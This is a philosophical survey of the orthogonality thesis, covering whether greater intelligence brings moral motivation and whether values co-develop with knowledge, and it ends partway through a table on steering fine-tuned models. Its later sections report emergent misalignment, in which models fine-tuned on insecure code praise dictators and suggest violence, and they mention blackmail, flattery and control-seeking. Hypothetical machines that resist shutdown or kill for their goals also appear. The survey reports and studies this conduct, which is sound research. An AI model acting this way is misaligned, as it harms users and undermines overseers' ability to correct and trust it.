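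Korsgaard's view suggests that a person can take means to an end only by regarding the end as worth pursuing. If so, perhaps a machine that never asks whether paperclips are worth having cannot take means to them at all. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, resists accounts that moralise instrumental reason in this way and wants to leave room for mere cleverness. People sometimes pursue ends they consider worthless. A man may know that revenge on a former colleague would do nobody any good, himself included, and still spend a year planning it with great skill.

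## The view that great intelligence brings moral motivation

Perhaps a much more intelligent mind would find out what is right and, as a result, want to do it. If so, nobody would need to build good goals into a superintelligence, because it would acquire them by thinking. A man who spends a year on a revenge he considers worthless seems to lack willpower rather than intelligence, but perhaps such a mind would not have this weakness.

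The argument for this needs five premises:

1. There are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. An agent that judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it.
4. This motivation is strong enough to settle what the agent does.
5. The moral facts condemn monstrous goals, such as turning people into paperclips.

If these premises are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would not pursue a monstrous goal. The premise that there are moral facts is called moral realism. The premise about motivation is called motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. Externalists deny this link and think a person could sincerely judge that stealing is wrong without caring at all. Neither realism nor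 internalism implies the other three premises. There could be moral facts that nobody can discover, and a minimal motivation may be too weak to change what anyone does.

Dung (2024) reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that realism and internalism are both fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would have held both. Dung thinks the true figure is lower because realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

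There is a good reason for that pattern. If an act is wrong whatever anyone wants, it is hard to see why knowing that it is wrong would guarantee a desire not to do it. Someone who thinks that moral judgements express feelings can easily explain the link, but is usually not a realist. A realist who is also an internalist has to reject Hume's view that belief alone motivates nobody, or hold that every agent capable of moral knowledge already wants to do right.

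### What Hume and Kant would predict

Immanuel Kant is Hume's best-known opponent on this point. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) attribute to him the view that greater rationality brings both better insight into what is moral and better motivation to act on it. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 considered what the two views imply if intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. If Hume is right, each generation could be more intelligent than the last and still have arbitrary values, but if Kant is right, and rationality increases along with intelligence, each generation should also be more moral.

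Kant's view is only partly reassuring, because later machines might reject as irrational the values people gave to earlier ones. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He noted that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case a machine could become far more intelligent without acquiring it. A 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog adds that Kant's prediction would apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine might be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being such an agent.

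Defenders of the argument from moral facts have less to prove than Kant, or than Korsgaard, who tries to derive respect for others from consistency. They can accept that Caligula is perfectly consistent. They only need to show that he is wrong about something, that a more intelligent Caligula would notice the mistake, and that he would then change.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover moral facts

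The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends the argument in a 2023 post, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. The author thinks that Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, would start to care about it if he were fully rational. Similarly, the author thinks a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would recognise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

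The main argument for this view is that intelligence is general. A machine able to take over the world would know calculus and would know that no bachelor is married. It could not learn either just by observing the world. If it can discover such truths, the author sees no reason why it could not discover moral ones. Humans seem to be a precedent, since evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet their descendants worked out that it is irrational not to care what happens to them on future Tuesdays.

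The post also warns against relying on how easily we can imagine a brilliant paperclip machine. We can just as easily imagine someone who reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which he denies, but we don't therefore expect a superintelligence to deny evolution. The author is about 85% confident in moral realism and roughly 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis.

A commenter on the post compared the possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many centres, each a coherent view of the world. Reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby centre. If nothing distinguishes the true centre from the others, a thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web will end up with coherent falsehoods. The author replied that reasoning can also let people grasp truths that their earlier beliefs did not contain.

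Mathematics gives this view some support, because mathematicians have discovered many truths that were no use to them. But the comparison with morality is imperfect, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs correct arithmetic for its plans, and not correct views about the value of human life. Mathematicians can also check one another's proofs, whereas nobody has found a step in Caligula's reasoning that he would have to admit was invalid.

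In an essay in the magazine Persuasion, a philosopher who works on the foundations of moral reasoning doubts that thinking could produce moral conclusions by itself. The philosopher argues, following Hume, that no operation of the mind leads from premises that only describe the world to a conclusion about what to do. On this view, people reach moral conclusions because they already have an instinctive sympathy for one another, and reasoning shows them how to act on it. A moral realist can answer that we may know some moral truths directly, without deriving them from anything else, as we seem to know the simplest truths of logic. But sympathy still explains the evidence from humans well, including evidence that people often cite for the view that intelligence brings moral motivation.

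Some of that evidence comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who explains in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* why he does not fully accept Yudkowsky's expectation of catastrophe. In a remark quoted at the start of the Bentham's Bulldog post, he says that people who accept "the practical version of the Orthogonality Thesis" can't regard education, knowledge and enlightenment as means of moral improvement. According to Dung's summary of his own paper, Aaronson also points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

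Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still think that education improves people. A student who already cares about others may learn that a policy she favours is hurting them, and stop supporting it. Her final goals stay the same, but she acts better because she knows more. The example of the scientists is also weak evidence. The Nazis persecuted many of those who left, including Albert Einstein, so these scientists did not need exceptional moral insight to oppose the regime.

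### Whether general intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument that AI threatens human survival uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They take this premise to be about general intelligence, the human kind but much greater. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They accept each premise when it is read in its own sense, but say the conclusion does not follow because the two senses differ.

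They then apply each sense to both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, and a mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it becomes unclear why the machine would be dangerous, since a chess program can be unbeatable and still have no information about the world beyond the board.

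Müller and Cannon's main example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary superintelligent version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about such machines expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realise that winning by better play is more honourable than by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why its thinking would be limited to how to win. An adult who plays chess with a small child can see that crushing the child is not the purpose of the game.

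Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. If a machine is good enough at reaching its goals in the real world, people will not be able to control it. Häggström cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental.

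This last step is too quick. A general may be able to ask whether a war is worth fighting, and this ability could serve some goal, but it does not follow that she uses it only to win the war. Häggström's reply does not depend on this step, because he agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals. He leaves open how often a machine would do so, and suggests that this may depend on its design. He expects a machine to change its goal only rarely, since it would judge the change by its present goal.

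He also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any statement that we can, but greater intelligence would make it harder to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese. Whether AlphaGo+++ would conclude that killing everyone is bad therefore depends on whether that is true, which depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leading to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is not bad as long as the number of wins stays the same.

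Nobody who calls mass killing bad is referring to the machine's goal, and Häggström goes on to consider other meanings. "Bad" might mean breaking more of the Ten Commandments, or reducing the world's total pleasure minus its suffering. AlphaGo+++ could easily find out that killing everyone is bad in both senses, but it would have no reason to care.

This also answers the complaint that the line between the machine's two sets of thoughts is arbitrary. AlphaGo+++ looks for ways to bribe its opponent because a bribe could win the game. It might also think hard about honour if it needed to predict what an honourable opponent would do. But being honourable would not help it win, so it has no reason to try to be honourable unless knowing what is honourable can motivate it directly.

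### What Häggström leaves open

Moral knowledge could lead the paperclip machine to act morally if what Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. This is the view that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that every such agent that learns it is compelled to act on it, which is a form of internalism. Häggström is sceptical of this view but does not claim to have refuted it, and he admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning about the machine.

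Häggström gives an example in which his own argument is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip machine could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if the machine switched, making paperclips had never been its final goal. But this answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, contrary to the Tall Order.

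There are also possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and it always ends at the same goal if the Tall Order is true. But there might be a few dozen endpoints, some good for people and some terrible, and designers would then need to start the machine on a path to a good one.

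Häggström cannot rule out the Tall Order, so he treats it as a reason to lower his estimate of the danger, but not to dismiss the danger. Suppose someone gives the Tall Order a probability of 0.3 and would otherwise estimate the risk of catastrophe at 10%. If the Tall Order removed the danger completely, the estimate would drop to 0.7 × 10% = 7%.

The Tall Order, if true, might not remove the danger completely, because the true morality might not favour human survival. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that we ought to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are not the best arrangement for that. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which such a machine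 would leave the Milky Way to us and use the other hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. But people could insist on this only if they controlled the machine's values, which they would not if the Tall Order were true.

### Knowing what is right without wanting to do it

Dung argues that Müller and Cannon's objection misdescribes the orthogonality thesis, which claims that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and correctly answer every question about what people ought to do. If its only final goal were paperclips, it would still have no motive to follow its own advice or to adopt a more moral goal. Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, which would make his original team less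 likely to win.

People do revise their final goals, however. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. But hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a cause, so even the drive for food does not always prevail. More plausibly, he also suggests that training may fix a machine's final goals independently of its reasoning, even if nothing similar happens in people.

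The reply that an agent can reason about morality without having moral goals works against anyone who infers moral motivation from reasoning ability alone. But as Dung acknowledges, it depends on the assumption that only things that serve a superintelligence's existing goals can motivate it. Internalists reject that assumption, so the reply does not address their view.

To see how much internalism would change, suppose that a machine gives each plan a score of

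S = *c* − *k* · *w*.

Here *c* is the number of paperclips the plan would produce, in millions; *w* is 1 if the machine judges the plan wrong and 0 otherwise; and *k* is the strength of the machine's moral motive. Suppose *k* is 50 and the machine can mine iron either under a town, which would kill the inhabitants, or in an empty desert.

| Plan | Paperclips (millions) | Does the machine judge it wrong? | Score |
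|---|---|---|---|
| Mine under the town | 1,000 | Yes | 950 |
| Mine in the desert, if the ore is good | 980 | No | 980 |
| Mine in the desert, if the ore is poor | 700 | No | 700 |

If the desert ore is good, the machine spares the town because of its moral judgement. Without the deduction, it would have mined under the town. If the desert ore is poor, it destroys the town even though it judges this wrong. Internalism is true of the machine in both cases, because judging a plan wrong always gives it some motivation not to carry the plan out. Its desire for paperclips can outweigh that motivation, a possibility Bostrom allowed for when he argued that his thesis could survive the failure of Hume's theory.

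One could object that the motive should grow with the seriousness of the wrong. If the machine deducted 50 for each of a thousand inhabitants, mining under the town would score −49,000, and it would choose the desert however poor the ore. Such a machine would be much safer, but internalism does not determine how large the deduction must be or how fast it must grow. The argument also needs the premise that moral motives outweigh all others in anyone who understands morality, and people who knowingly do wrong are evidence against it.

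The example puts some limit on which goals a fully rational agent could have. If moral realism and internalism are both true, and an agent with full epistemic rationality would know the moral facts, then no such agent could care about paperclips alone. It could still care about them enough to kill for them, while having correct beliefs and choosing the best means to what it wanted overall.

Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. An internalist could call it practically irrational if its moral judgements didn't motivate it, but that wouldn't make it a worse planner. Dung grants the strongest version of internalism for the sake of argument, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and says that even this does not rule out a superintelligence with no moral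 motive at all.

He illustrates this with amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but are completely unmoved by it. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but never feels inclined to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say that when she calls stealing wrong, she is not making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she means only that other people call it "wrong". On this account, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely meant what it said.

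The argument therefore faces a dilemma. If moral knowledge requires moral motivation, then no one can show that a superintelligence would have the knowledge without showing that it would have the motivation, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If moral knowledge does not require motivation, a superintelligence may have the knowledge and ignore it. A defender could avoid the dilemma by finding an ability that brings moral motivation and that a superintelligence must have for some other reason.

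### Newer defences

*Against Coercion* (2026), one of the more recent defences of this view, compares moral truths to mathematical ones and argues that, if they are real in the same way, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree about them. It describes moral laws as requirements that any rational agent might recognise as binding, and accepts that a machine that recognised them would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to.

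The prediction applies to an AI that is a genuine moral agent, and *Against Coercion* says such an agent has a duty to pursue the good. But an agent may not fulfil its duty. A person can recognise a promise as binding and still break it, so agreement about moral truths would not be enough to make the prediction true. If being a genuine moral agent includes having a strong motive to do right, the prediction follows, but we would still need a reason to expect a superintelligence to be such an agent.

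*A testable approach to AI value alignment*, a forum post, imagines that a superintelligence arrived in the 1800s and that people aligned it with the values of the time, so it permitted slavery. If we think something would have gone wrong, we seem to want machines to do more than copy their makers' values. The post argues that where a goal describes a discoverable property, reasoning and investigation could lead different agents to the same values.

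This is right about goals of that kind. A machine whose goal was to do whatever is just would have a reason to investigate slavery, and might condemn it while its makers still approved of it. But somebody has to give the machine that goal first, as with the machine whose goal was to do what its makers meant. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could investigate justice as thoroughly and still have no reason to free anyone.

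Designers may be able to give a machine a moral goal without settling the dispute about internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate by themselves. *Meta-ethics and AI* distinguishes moral motivation from moral intention, a plan-like state that commits an agent to a course of action for a moral reason. Asking for moral intentions in a machine does not presuppose internalism. An externalist could therefore try to build a machine that acts for moral reasons, although she would not expect intelligence alone to make it do so.

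### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to accept the argument's conclusion without having heard its premises. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine experiments with 3,895 participants in all. They described an imaginary AI called OmegaAI, or in some experiments a man called Tom, and asked participants how moral they expected the AI or the man to be. On average, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

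Participants might have taken "moral" to mean only "knowledgeable about morality", so later experiments asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others. Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. In one of these experiments, 365 people in the UK read that a breakthrough had made OmegaAI or Tom superintelligent. They rated the resulting changes on a scale from −50 (a drastic reduction) to 50 (a drastic increase). They expected moral competence to rise more than moral motivation, but they still expected a clear rise in motivation, averaging about 0.9 of a standard deviation for both the AI and the man. They also expected the AI and the man to become more trustworthy and more dangerous.

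These experiments measured what people believe about machines, not how machines behave, so they do not show whether intelligence brings moral motivation. They may help explain why the idea is so appealing. Participants made the same inference about Tom, and it may be reasonable when applied to humans, who usually have some sympathy to begin with.

Myers and Everett acknowledge growing evidence that more capable current AI systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. If they are right, the correlation comes from how developers choose to train models rather than from intelligence, and it could disappear if developers chose differently.

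## The view that intelligence and values develop together

Many critics of the orthogonality thesis grant that a brilliant paperclip machine could exist, but think this tells us little about real minds. Brains and trained networks acquire their values through the same process that gives them their knowledge. If so, we should expect goals to vary with ability (contrary to the tendency claim) and not to occupy a separate part of the mind (contrary to the structural claim). *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) gives an early version of this criticism, arguing that a possible mind may still be unstable, or so rare among possible minds that we can neglect it. Some utility functions do not map coherently onto the physics of our universe, and an agent with one of them would not achieve its aims.

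### How animals came to value things

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen bases the criticism on biology. An animal that bites into a bitter berry spits it out. If animals had no sense of taste, natural selection would still remove those that eat poisonous berries, but only by killing them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like taste "vicarious selectors" because they stop a harmful action before it kills the animal. Even a single cell has one, since its membrane lets food in and keeps toxins out. A bat's echolocation sorts its surroundings into insects to chase, obstacles to avoid and empty space.

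These mechanisms inform the animal and evaluate its situation at the same time. A foul smell is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food will make the animal ill. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. Heylighen concludes that animals never form a neutral picture of the world and then add their values to it. He also denies that they have a single utility function. Many selectors work side by side, and the crack of a twig can immediately replace hunger with fear.

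This is good evidence against the structural claim for animals, but weaker evidence about which abilities can go with which values. A retriever finds a shot bird using the sense of smell its ancestors needed for hunting, then carries the bird to somebody else instead of eating it. Breeders changed what the dog does with its prey while keeping most of what makes it good at finding prey. So even in animals, an ability can come to serve a purpose other than the one it evolved for. But breeders have never produced a dog that cares only about paperclips, and nothing in the biology suggests they could.

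### Choosing what to ignore

Heylighen has another argument, which does not depend on where values came from. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers. No agent could examine them all, so it needs some way of ignoring nearly all of them. Researchers call this the frame problem, and Heylighen thinks that values solve it by marking a few possibilities as relevant.

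He infers that a machine with one overriding goal could never work out how to achieve it. A machine trying to make paperclips would have to consider an endless list of obstacles, such as hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but brings rust. If he is right, the possibility claim is also in doubt, at least for single-minded agents that must act in a complicated world.

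But the argument shows only that an agent needs a filter, which need not come from survival or human values. The chess program AlphaZero learned from its own games which positions tend to lead to a win, and it concentrates on those instead of examining 4 × 10^88 sequences. If its makers had rewarded it for losing, the same procedure would have produced a different filter. A paperclip machine could likewise learn to focus on steel and ignore sonnets. It could operate without a complete list of obstacles, as a paperclip company does.

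The argument does count against the structural claim. AlphaZero's estimate that a position is good combines knowledge of chess with the aim of winning, and nobody could reverse that aim throughout the network by changing one number in it. Its makers could train a new network for the reversed aim, but that would replace much of what the program had learned.

Heylighen argues that language models avoid the frame problem by producing plausible continuations of a text without first listing all the possible ones. Because most authors express conventional moral views, the plausible continuations are mostly decent. A model completing "Killing innocent people is" will produce something like "morally wrong". If someone asks it to design a system that maximises paperclip production, its answer will not include human flesh as a raw material, since almost nothing in its training would make that plausible.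 He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learned knowledge and values together from the same texts.

He also concedes that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends guardrails against this. Such guardrails would be largely unnecessary if common decency guided every step of a model's plans. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, points out that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter their users and use tools unsafely. He thinks a very capable system with a corrupt objective is coherent, so developers have to build in the ability to question an objective. He accepts that the boundary is not sharp, because a system trained on human deliberation may pick up habits of reasoning that look wise.

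If the same texts give these models both ability and decency, the two will be correlated, but intelligence will not be the cause. A culture that prized sorting pebbles would produce texts that praised it, and a model trained on them would probably favour pebble-sorting. That would count against the tendency claim, but it would give no reason to expect human values from a mind trained on something else.

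### What happens to a goal when its concepts change

Semiotics, the study of signs, suggests a more general reason why goals might change with intelligence. On one view, a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. A goal is a sign inside the agent that stands for a state the agent wants to bring about. As the agent learns more, it relates that sign to new ones, which changes the sign's meaning, so a much more intelligent agent cannot have exactly the same goal as a simple one.

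Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an example we can use to check how much a goal would change. Suppose engineers who know about atoms but not about nuclei want a machine to make diamonds. In the machine's model of the world, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts objects of type 6 bonded to exactly four others of type 6. The machine then does experiments that support nuclear physics. Its best theory now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic objects of type 6 for the utility function to count.

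If the engineers allowed the machine to consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, the simplest explanation for its experiments might be that a gigantic computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the machine the results. The machine would then try to increase the number of diamonds outside the simulation. It would keep its goal by giving up the true theory, so it would fail in epistemic rationality.

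Another machine might accept nuclear physics but still value only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms. It would give the true theory a very high probability but not care what happens if that theory is true. Arbital notes that it would behave exactly like the first machine, since both act only for the sake of worlds made of indivisible atoms. The second machine's beliefs fit the evidence, so an agent can be fully epistemically rational and still have a goal stated in outdated terms, though that goal is now nearly useless to the people who wanted diamonds.

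The engineers would want a machine that decides that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and carries on making diamonds. The natural reply to the argument from semiotics is likewise that a richer description of a goal can pick out the same target as a poorer one. A jeweller who learns that diamonds are made of carbon, for example, understands them better but wants the same stones as before.

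However, it may not do so in every case. Once the machine knows about neutrons, it can ask whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier because it has two extra neutrons. The old goal did not distinguish them, and the machine cannot learn from any experiment which ones it ought to care about. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much we care about a mind with some of the parts of a human one.

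Learning can therefore force an agent to make a choice about its goal that evidence does not settle. The choice is minor for the diamond machine, since it will turn the world's carbon into diamond either way, and nothing in nuclear physics will make it care about people. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that discovering what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. For example, people who learn that minds are made of parts should keep valuing subjective experience. This is advice about how to revise a goal, and an agent could be built not to follow it.

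### A corridor with an extra place

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to find a procedure for translating goals from one model of the world to another. His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

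De Blanc looks for a translation φ(*o* | *s*), which is the probability that a place *s* in the new model corresponds to a place *o* in the old one. He also looks for a translation in the other direction. A good pair of translations lets each model imitate the other, so that they predict nearly the same movements and the same sights. A program started from random guesses and improved them step by step, and he kept the best of ten runs. The utility of a new place is then

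U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · U_old(*o*), summed over all the old places *o*.

The table shows the result of the translation for the agent's original goal, and what the result would be for a different goal in the third of the four places.

| Place in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if the old goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the old goal was the third place | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

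The original goal stays the same because the agent can see the right end and both models contain one. The other goal becomes less definite. The old third place corresponds best to the new fourth one, but the middle of the new corridor gets about half the utility because it could be either of the old middle places. An agent that counted from the left would have the same beliefs about the corridor but would have given the new third place a utility of 1.

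de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It works here because the two corridors have nearly the same structure. Physics has often changed more than that, since Newton's theory is not just relativity with fewer details. One could choose the translation that distorts the old theory least, but somebody would have to decide how to measure distortion.

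### The obliqueness thesis

In a reply to a comment on her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor says that choosing such a measure seems more like a preference than something rationality could settle. This is one of her reasons for rejecting two extreme views. The first, which she calls the Diagonality Thesis, is that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. The second is the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that having a strange goal creates no extra difficulty for an agent. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. She also denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with reflection and values that stay fixed.

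One of her arguments is that preferences should tend to become more consistent as agents become more intelligent. Real agents cannot calculate the expected utility of everything they might do, so a weak mind will have preferences that do not fit a utility function. A powerful mind with such preferences would lose resources, like Maurice with his circular ones. If she is right, intelligence affects the form of values much more than their content, since Caligula's preferences could become perfectly consistent without becoming any kinder.

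Taylor also argues that some goals suit a given mind better than others. Let K(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, its shortest description in bits. On her reading, the strong thesis implies that

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + a constant.

An agent takes fewer bits to describe if its goal reuses concepts its mind already has. Suppose a goal takes 500 bits to describe from scratch, but the mind's existing concepts supply 20 of them. If each extra bit halves a design's probability, as it does for the programs that AIXI considers, this goal is 2^20, or about a million, times more probable in that mind than an unrelated goal that also takes 500 bits.

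This argument is a serious objection to treating all goals as equally likely, although developers do not choose designs by drawing programs at random. It gives less support to the hope that intelligence favours human values, because a mind that knows a great deal has concepts for steel wire and factories as well as for friendship, and these make paperclip-making simpler to specify as a goal too. Taylor doubts that this would last, since she expects paperclips to seem most natural as a goal to minds of roughly human intelligence and less natural to more advanced ones.

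Taylor's main model of limited reasoning is logical induction, an idealised method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, and different logical inductors may end up with different probabilities for them, so even unlimited reflection need not produce agreement. But no one can reliably tell in advance which statements these are, and an inductor keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit those it assigns to other statements. If it had a symbol for utility, its probabilities for statements about what has utility would change in the same way. Taylor finds no part of the system that could count as its values and that stays fixed under reflection.

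A commenter replied that if a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the difficulty comes from the goal, and the strong thesis already allows for goals that are hard to compute. A designer could also keep the utility function outside the inductor and use the inductor only to estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce. Taylor's point would then apply to what counts as a paperclip, as it did with carbon-14. Logical induction shows that a good reasoner can lack a separate part for its values, but it doesn't show that all good reasoners must.

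The argument is most convincing when applied to people. Taylor observes that human values depend partly on language, which changes as people learn and reflect. Someone may at first say that she helps others for her own sake, and later say that she looks after herself for their sake, though her behavior hardly changes. There may be no fact about whether her final goal is her own welfare or other people's.

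Another commenter thought that the weak thesis still holds. For any consistent utility function stated in terms that closely match reality, some path of training should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent that has it. Taylor does not dispute this, and says that entities like the paperclip machine seem possible. The two mostly disagree about how strongly intelligence affects values in practice, which nobody knows how to measure. On a scale where 0 degrees means that intelligence and values converge and 90 means that they are independent, Taylor guesses 3 and the commenter guesses 60. She admits that it is unclear what her number measures.

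Her view is not especially reassuring. If intelligence changes values in ways that people would not have chosen, a superintelligence may be unable to keep the human values its makers gave it.

### Training on insecure code

With language models, researchers can change what a system learns and see which values change with it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a small amount of narrow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, could change a model's apparent values very broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a previously well-behaved model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

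*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes control experiments in which models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that someone had supposedly requested for a harmless educational purpose. The faulty code alone therefore does not explain the change, which depended on the context in which the model saw the code.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) contrasts a misalignment rate of 20% in the original work with 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, and suggests that the selection of questions explains the gap. Its own experiments trained each model on 5,400 code examples and compared an insecure version with a secure one, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. In one comparison, the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1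 completed a sentence with "end the friendship", while the insecure version wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun."

This result counts against Heylighen's claim that learning from human texts makes unethical continuations highly improbable. Both versions of the model had learned from the same body of text, and a few thousand further examples were enough to make violence a plausible continuation for one of them. But the result also counts against the view that a model's values can be changed independently of one another, because training that changed how the model wrote code also changed its opinions about dictators.

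*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that other teams have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks, and in models trained to reason step by step. It also reports that Minder and colleagues consider training only on narrow data an unrealistic substitute for full training, and recommend mixing in harmless examples. This limits what the experiments can tell us about the tendency claim, which concerns the minds that training actually produces. The experiments show how values can change under unusual training, but not how often they change this way when a developer trains a model for release.

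### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. *Follow the Gradient* summarises a 2026 finding that this narrow solution is less stable than becoming generally misaligned, and fits the training examples less well. Different kinds of bad training also push models toward a similar internal representation of general misalignment. If this is right, some combinations of behaviour are much easier for a model to learn than others, which is evidence against the simplest form of the tendency claim. Taylor similarly argues that a mind will more easily acquire values that reuse what it already contains.

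Researchers disagree about why the broad solution is easier. On one account, the model treats its training examples as evidence about their author. Someone who competently writes insecure code without being asked is probably malicious, so the model adjusts its idea of the author it is imitating, and this affects its answers on every subject. The account fits the control experiment, since a teacher of a security course has a good reason to write insecure code. It also makes beliefs and values harder to separate, because behaviour that looks like new values follows from something like a belief about who is speaking.

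Other accounts involve a malicious character already present in the model, or accidents of the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that each account rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. It adds that different bad examples have somewhat different effects. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

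### Looking for a separate part

If a model's values were thoroughly mixed with its knowledge, nobody could change them by intervening on one small part of its internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that such interventions work to some extent. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and is associated with a kind of character. Suppressing this pattern during training on bad data prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to a model that had not been trained on bad data caused such misalignment. However, editing the finished model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, did not remove the misalignment.

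In a related experiment, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which made it broadly misaligned. The experimenters had already extracted a pattern associated with honesty from the original model. They then used two versions of a method that added this pattern to the misaligned model's activity as it wrote.

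| | Original model | After risky data | After adding honesty (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers (%) | 0.0 | 40.7 | 24.2 and 20.8 |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 and 60.6 |
| Honesty score (%) | 56.3 | 46.2 | 79.4 and 74.6 |

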